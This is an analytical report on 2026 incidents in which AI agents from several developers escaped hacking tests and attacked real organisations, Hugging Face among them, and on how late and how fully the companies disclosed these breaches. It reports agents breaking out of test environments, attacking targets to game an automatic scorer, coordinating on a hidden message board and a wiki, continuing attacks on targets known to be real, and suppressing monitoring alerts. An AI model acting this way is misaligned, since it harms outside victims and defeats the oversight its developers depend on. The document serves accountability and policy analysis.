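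### Hugging Face finds an intruder, and OpenAI finds the cause

The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. The company detected it that week and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models users download.

OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies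 had been investigating the same break-in, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The alert was internal, but Hugging Face had publicised the attack three days earlier and then helped establish the connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face's disclosure.

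OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders investigated another alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the main attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if the May observation had reached them. These warnings came before the break-in, so they do not add to the time OpenAI took to disclose it.

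### How OpenAI's account grew

The Record noted that OpenAI's first statement did not cover what data the agent had accessed, how long it had access, or which software was vulnerable. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue also wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

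On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, and Hugging Face published a report that came to 23 pages when a Fortune (2026) journalist printed it. OpenAI now disclosed the four outside accounts, named the vulnerable software, and clarified that the unnamed "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The last point mattered to customers, who might have expected the same model in OpenAI's next product.

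OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the software's name for a week, because the agents had used a flaw that its maker did not know about. That reason does not apply to the agents' message board, because OpenAI could have mentioned their communication without naming the software. It first described the board publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to the technical report's chronology, in the first hours of 20 July responders shut down 311 software repositories that the agents used for messages. Some staff therefore knew before OpenAI published its first statement that the agents were communicating, although they may not have understood how much it mattered.

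### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI had said only that a combination of models was involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than previously believed.

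OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI partly agreed in an account published the same day. It still called looking up solutions a primary motive, but added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer.

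The investigation provides very little information about the timing of disclosure. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, and the three researchers did not see the company's technical report before it was published. Nobody independent has therefore confirmed when OpenAI first knew enough to warn Hugging Face.

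OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the researchers said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that being too harsh might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings. An investigator appointed by a regulator would have less reason to worry about this.

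### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Reviewers found signs of trouble on the first day, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July the reviewers had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

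All three happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several leading developers. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
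- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It then used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to go further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

On 27 July, Anthropic contacted Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The announcement did not name the organisations, so the third could not easily have recognised itself. Anthropic also notified the operators of the public registry where Mythos 5 had placed the package, but did not say whether anyone had warned the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

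The announcement praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed reasons why Anthropic's incidents were different. One was that Anthropic had found them through a "proactive review". The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic began it only after a competitor's disclosure, about three months after the first break-in.

### Irregular's other clients

Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that "relevant labs were notified in late July". However, Anthropic appears to have alerted Irregular first. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew of the faulty setup until Anthropic's own review found it, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular may then have checked its other clients' tests and warned them, which would make the accounts consistent. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July,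 which supports this order of events.

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI wrote that the affected parties had been notified, but did not say when that happened or when the break-in took place.

The same announcement covered a separate case at the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute had given models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not made clear how they were allowed to use it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities and trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project.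 The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. It published an account the next day and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the models had contacted.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target, and it blamed Irregular's setup. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* called the details "scarce". Meta compared the case with those at other companies and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

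Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials it had found in the other two. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering. She said that the model had stopped each time it identified the company as real, and that Google had made sure all three companies knew. Ortutay reports that Google disclosed the break-ins after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

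The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. Irregular had repaired the fault, and if Google told the victims promptly, they had the warning they needed. But the silence left a misleading impression. In early August, articles about Irregular, such as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), named three affected developers but not Google. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Google's models had stayed inside their tests, though Google and Irregular knew otherwise.

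### Government websites

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI responded that its models "took actions we did not intend".

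The delay is hard to judge because the date OpenAI discovered the entry is not public. If OpenAI found it only in September, while searching old records, its monitoring had missed it for three months, but the company may have told Australia promptly. If OpenAI found it during its July review, it waited weeks to tell the Australian government.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and the company found no evidence that they had compromised either. The same day, the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. "Unexpected" use could mean either reading a public page or attempting a hack, so the term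 is too vague to show how serious such cases are.

Outsiders had exposed another OpenAI case on 4 September, when a group called the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

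### The dates side by side

The first table gives the five dates for each case. For the tests by Irregular and the British institute, "discovery" is the day the developer or the institute learned of the problem. The dates for Meta and Google are based on the assumption that Irregular contacted them between 27 July, when Anthropic notified Irregular, and 31 July.

| Case (all dates in 2026) | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Notice to the public |
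| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | EU authorities, date unknown | 21 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, two of three reached by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | By 4 August | Unknown | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, British institute's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 28 July, since the institute is part of government | 4 August |
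| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 27–31 July | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | 27–31 July | By 18 September | Unknown | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | Unknown | By 24 September | By 24 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September |

The second table turns these dates into days. It leaves out the US government websites, for which only one date is known.

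| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to those affected | Discovery to the public | Event to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | At most 6 | 6 | Unknown |
| British institute's tests | 0–3 | At most 7 | 7 | 7–10 |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown | 5–9 | Unknown |
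| Google, Irregular's tests | 57–91 | At most 53 | 49–53 | 110–140 |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 98 |

OpenAI's two intervals after discovery in the Hugging Face case would each be a day longer if counted from the alert of 19 July instead of the link made on 20 July. The column for government notice is nearly empty, so outsiders cannot calculate the one interval that the new state and EU reporting rules regulate.

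### Why some companies took longer

Most of the delay at Anthropic came from late discovery. At least 85 days passed before anyone noticed, and publication followed six days later. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the harm held the main records and examined them only after an outside event. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, although it could not tell whose model it was, so the firm's statement that the affected companies had not identified the activity themselves is too broad.

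Each disclosure also helped someone else discover a problem. Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI connect its alert to the attack, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's findings apparently led Irregular to warn three more developers. If OpenAI had waited 50 days after discovery, roughly as Google did, it would have published on 8 September, and Irregular might have kept running tests with the same fault until then. This sequence is the best evidence from these cases for telling the public early, even when the victims already know.

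Verification explains less of the delay. Anthropic took two days to find its incidents among 141,006 runs, and OpenAI needed about a day to connect its alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI took five more weeks to work out the full scale, but it published preliminary findings first and corrected them later. Google's three break-ins used simple methods and ended early, so it is hard to see why confirming them would have taken seven weeks.

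The victims wanted different things. Hugging Face wanted more published. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and promised to release only one, with light redactions. No company has claimed that a victim asked it to keep an incident secret. As in the extortion case of August 2025, customers of the unnamed victims depended on those organisations to warn them.

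Lawyers were involved in at least one case. OpenAI's technical report lists outside counsel among its main partners in the response, along with the security company CrowdStrike and other experts retained to assist counsel. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly because this can help keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit. There is no public evidence that legal advice delayed OpenAI's first announcement, which came within a day. Google's reported view that disclosure was not "required" could have been a legal judgement, as the word suggests, or equally a decision about publicity.

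Outside pressure best explains the timing of Google's announcement and of OpenAI's admission about the wiki. It probably also led OpenAI to give more detail about the Hugging Face attack, although the company had promised more from the start. Anthropic published its July findings without any known press inquiry. It was less forthcoming in October, when it described further unintended activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Sources told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form (quoted in Willison 2026).

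### One supplier's fault or four companies' failures

Irregular confirmed in September that the incidents at all four of its clients came from the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that separate announcements made a problem at one supplier look like a string of independent breakouts. On this reading, the cases are better evidence of how developers manage suppliers than of what their models can do.

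Constantin is right about the shared cause, which means that counting announcements exaggerates the number of separate safety failures. But Constantin dates all the incidents to May, whereas Anthropic's began in April and the dates of those at OpenAI and Meta are unknown. The shared cause also does not explain the most serious case, the attack on Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular had no part in that attack, which came from OpenAI's own test environment.

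Irregular was not solely at fault. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and had different expectations about internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran. Each developer had supplied a model with reduced safeguards, and apparently none noticed for weeks or months that its model had left the test. A statement that blamed only Irregular would also have hidden a difference between the models. Once they had evidence that a target was real, Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while Google's model reportedly stopped.

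A joint announcement in early August could have explained the common cause once and then listed what each model did. Irregular was in the best position to organise one because it knew about all four clients. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed the post so that it and "some of the relevant parties" could complete their disclosure processes. This resembles an embargo, but it had no public end date, so each developer could decide when, or whether, to disclose. A 45-day deadline like CERT/CC's, counted from 29 July, would have expired on 12 September, six days before Google confirmed its case.

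Separate announcements also make it impossible to count the victims. The developers reported eight in total (Anthropic and Google three each, OpenAI and Meta one each), but the true number may be lower because some companies may have been counted more than once. All four developers described a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and if Irregular gave several of them the same test, their models may have attacked the same company. That company would have needed one warning covering every model that got in, so that it could check for all of them at once.

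## September to December 2026: how governments and the public responded

Members of Congress began questioning OpenAI ten days after it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By mid-November the company faced two Senate inquiries, a lawsuit from California, and another from advocacy groups that also sued four of its competitors. Some critics objected to the break-ins, some to how late or how little the companies had disclosed, and many to both. Other developers were watching how officials responded. Punishing late disclosure gives companies a reason to report incidents, but they may keep quiet if officials punish only the incident itself.

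### Questions from Congress

The earliest questions were mainly about security. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments. In August, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) wrote to ask for a detailed timeline and for public release of the logs by the 24th. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked when the agents began the test and when they first tried to get past OpenAI's security.

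OpenAI published its technical report two days after that deadline. Casar wrote in a follow-up letter that the incident was far larger than it had appeared from OpenAI's first disclosures, and that important questions from August remained unanswered. Casar also criticised OpenAI for letting its tests continue after the earlier warnings.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked most directly about timing. He wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, five days after outsiders revealed that AI agents had filled an old German wiki with messages (Blumenthal, 2026). The researchers who found the posts had suggested that OpenAI knew about them by June and took steps to cut off access. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, why it had not disclosed this, and when it had told the safety committee that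 advises its board. If the researchers are right, OpenAI kept the wiki episode from the public for at least 66 days, longer than Google kept quiet about its three break-ins.

Blumenthal also objected to the limits OpenAI placed on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Citing the *New York Times*, he wrote that the company had let them see data from only one week. The investigators gave a longer period, 26 June to 13 July.

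Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the next day. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents were misbehaving. He also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its August report. According to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he added that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

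Fuller disclosure in August might not have prevented Hawley's investigation. That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley cited such warnings in his letter and said he would investigate them along with the break-in.

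### Late notice to Australia and Washington

Ortutay reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained mainly about how long OpenAI took to reveal that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal, although the intrusion had done little visible damage.

In October, the US government made a similar complaint, this time about Anthropic. One of the company's internal research agents had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the department never processed the applications because they were incomplete, and that the police system flagged the tip as spam. But Anthropic did not tell the governments about these events until months later.

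The White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn describes the order as the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers, because it had presented its earlier measures as voluntary.

The order might not have prevented the delay that prompted it. Kahn understood that Anthropic had discovered the incidents only recently, while searching old logs. If so, it could not have reported them before then. Requiring companies to monitor agents while they work, or to search their logs regularly, would have helped more in this case than a shorter deadline for telling the government.

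### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta filed a lawsuit on 16 November with OpenAI as the only defendant.

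The state's two main claims rest on older, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Bonta did not need to show that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. This helped his case because the state agency that receives reports under SB 53 had already said the break-in fell below that law's threshold.

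In the opening paragraphs of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices, rather than of missing a reporting deadline. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards from those models during tests and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

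The state also complains about what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. It says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On those figures, OpenAI made at most about a third of them public. The totals do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

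Accounts of the suit differ in emphasis. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, emphasised the accusation that OpenAI had obstructed state investigators. Bonta's newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), stressed that the company had put "growth and speed ahead of safety" and disregarded red flags. The state is pursuing both complaints, but its demand for changes to OpenAI's practices depends mostly on the lack of safeguards and monitoring.

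OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also defended the company's openness, saying it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also broken into real organisations. But his statement does not address the charge that OpenAI withheld details of most of its incidents from the state.

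The state may also have overstated parts of its case. It refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", but if it means the Australian portal, the contents were aggregate statistics, according to Australia's government.

The financial penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled users as a million violations by each, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

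### Proposals for federal rules

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying them, and the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Blumenthal cited OpenAI's failures as evidence that the country needs mandatory independent audits. But a review just before deployment could come too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing.

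ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, planned to introduce a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Casar would sponsor it in the House. Sanders argued that company leaders themselves admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

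Supporters of a legal pause think voluntary pauses cannot last. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) argued that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. The employee was one of 1,134 people in the industry who had asked the US government in July for a way to slow the AI race.

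The main argument against restrictions is that they help China. In an August letter about access to AI models, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) warned that uncertainty over federal rules could lead developers to delay releases and allies to doubt that American models would stay available. It noted that shares in a Chinese AI developer subject to US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The rise is weak evidence, because it reflects investors' expectations and could have had many other causes. The letter's other example, Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model to investigate its break-in, is better evidence.

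OpenAI wanted a national law too. According to The Next Web, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expected an opportunity when a new Congress arrived in early 2027. OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

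That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki, where the agents posted messages, or the Australian portal, which held public statistics. OpenAI's proposal would therefore probably leave out two of the cases in which critics most objected to the company's silence. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, as a cynical reading of OpenAI's stance, that the company could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

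The legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November faces a Congress that has struggled to pass even narrow technology bills. ABC News pointed out that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety had repeatedly stalled, and that lawmakers had done little with a 2024 Senate report on AI.

### Strict liability

Hawley had asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn compares strict liability for AI to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for any injuries it causes.

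Supporters of strict liability want to give AI companies a stronger reason to control their models. It would also help victims who would struggle to prove carelessness because they cannot see a developer's internal records. Kahn lists three objections: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The first is plausible because a major disaster could cost more than the company responsible can pay. The second is stronger because someone who publishes a model's weights cannot monitor its users or withdraw it, but could still have to pay for harm those users cause. As for the third, a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself.

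Strict liability could either increase or reduce disclosure. Victims would no longer need to prove negligence, so companies would have less reason to avoid recording their models' dangers. But victims would still need to know whose model caused the harm, which Hugging Face could not tell at first. A company that is certain to pay damages once its victims find out has a strong reason not to tell them. Strict liability would therefore work best alongside a duty to notify victims.

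### Did early disclosers fare better?

In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers incidents ranging from the attack on Hugging Face to an agent that got around a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. The defendants included companies that had disclosed incidents quickly and others that had done so slowly, as well as SpaceX, which was not among the four developers whose models' break-ins became public that summer.

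| Case | Discovery to public disclosure | Who made it public | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 1 day | OpenAI | Questions from Congress; California's suit |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | 6 days | Anthropic | Advocacy groups' suit |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | 5–9 days | Meta | Advocacy groups' suit |
| Google, Irregular's tests | 49–53 days | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | Advocacy groups' suit |
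| OpenAI, German wiki | At least 66 days, if the researchers are right | Outside researchers | Blumenthal's questions |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | Unknown | Australia's prime minister | Complaint of delay |
| Anthropic, visa forms and police tip | Unknown | Anthropic and the press | White House order |

Judged on timing alone, early disclosure seems to have been a mistake. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day, and its home state, California, later sued it. Google waited about seven weeks, and California did not include it in the suit.

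But the cases differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than Google's break-ins, in which the model reportedly stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. Other developers had admitted weeks earlier to problems at the same supplier, so Google's announcement was less surprising. A company's size could help or hurt it, because a large company can absorb a penalty more easily but is also a more attractive target. Political relations matter too. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users, and Anthropic had been in dispute with the Trump administration since before the summer.

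Comparing incidents at the same company removes some of these differences. In July, Anthropic disclosed within six days that its models had broken into three organisations, and the administration kept its measures voluntary. In October, Anthropic described incidents involving visa forms and a police tip. These had done almost no damage, but Anthropic had told the governments months late, and the White House issued an order. The response was stronger in October even though the harm was smaller, which suggests that officials cared about the delay. But governments were the victims in October, and a summer of similar news had probably made them less patient.

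OpenAI's quick disclosure in July did not protect it from blame for a serious attack, and its later omissions gave critics something else to investigate. The first questions from the House were mostly about how the company secured its tests. Fifty days after OpenAI's first announcement, Blumenthal wrote because the agents' activities had turned out to be more extensive than the company had disclosed.

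### Does punishing candour teach silence?

Some of California's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its research, published a month later, showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

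Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $30 million. If the company cares only about money, it will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. OpenAI and Google both learned in September that outsiders can expose such incidents, but a company may still think exposure is unlikely if its victims have noticed nothing.

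Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for rules that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, and OpenAI asked for stronger rules on 21 August. A company can still choose to break a law that requires it to report, so the size of the penalty matters, although the usual argument for such a law is that it removes the choice. The table applies different rules to the same invented company, with annual revenue of $10 billion.

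| Rule | Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
| --- | --- |
| No duty to report | 33% |
| Duty with a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation in California | 32% |
| Duty with a $300 million fine, the EU maximum for this company | 3% |
| No duty, but legal protection that halves the cost of disclosing | 17% |

California's maximum fine gives companies little extra reason to disclose an incident, even one that the state's law covers. The larger fine makes staying silent a bad choice unless the company is almost certain that nobody will find out. Legal protection for companies that report promptly also encourages disclosure, but victims might then have to give up some of their compensation.

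Regulators can also make exposure more likely by demanding records. California questioned OpenAI directly and learned of more than 80 losses of control, about three times as many as the company had reportedly made public. The state said OpenAI still refused to provide detailed information about all of them.
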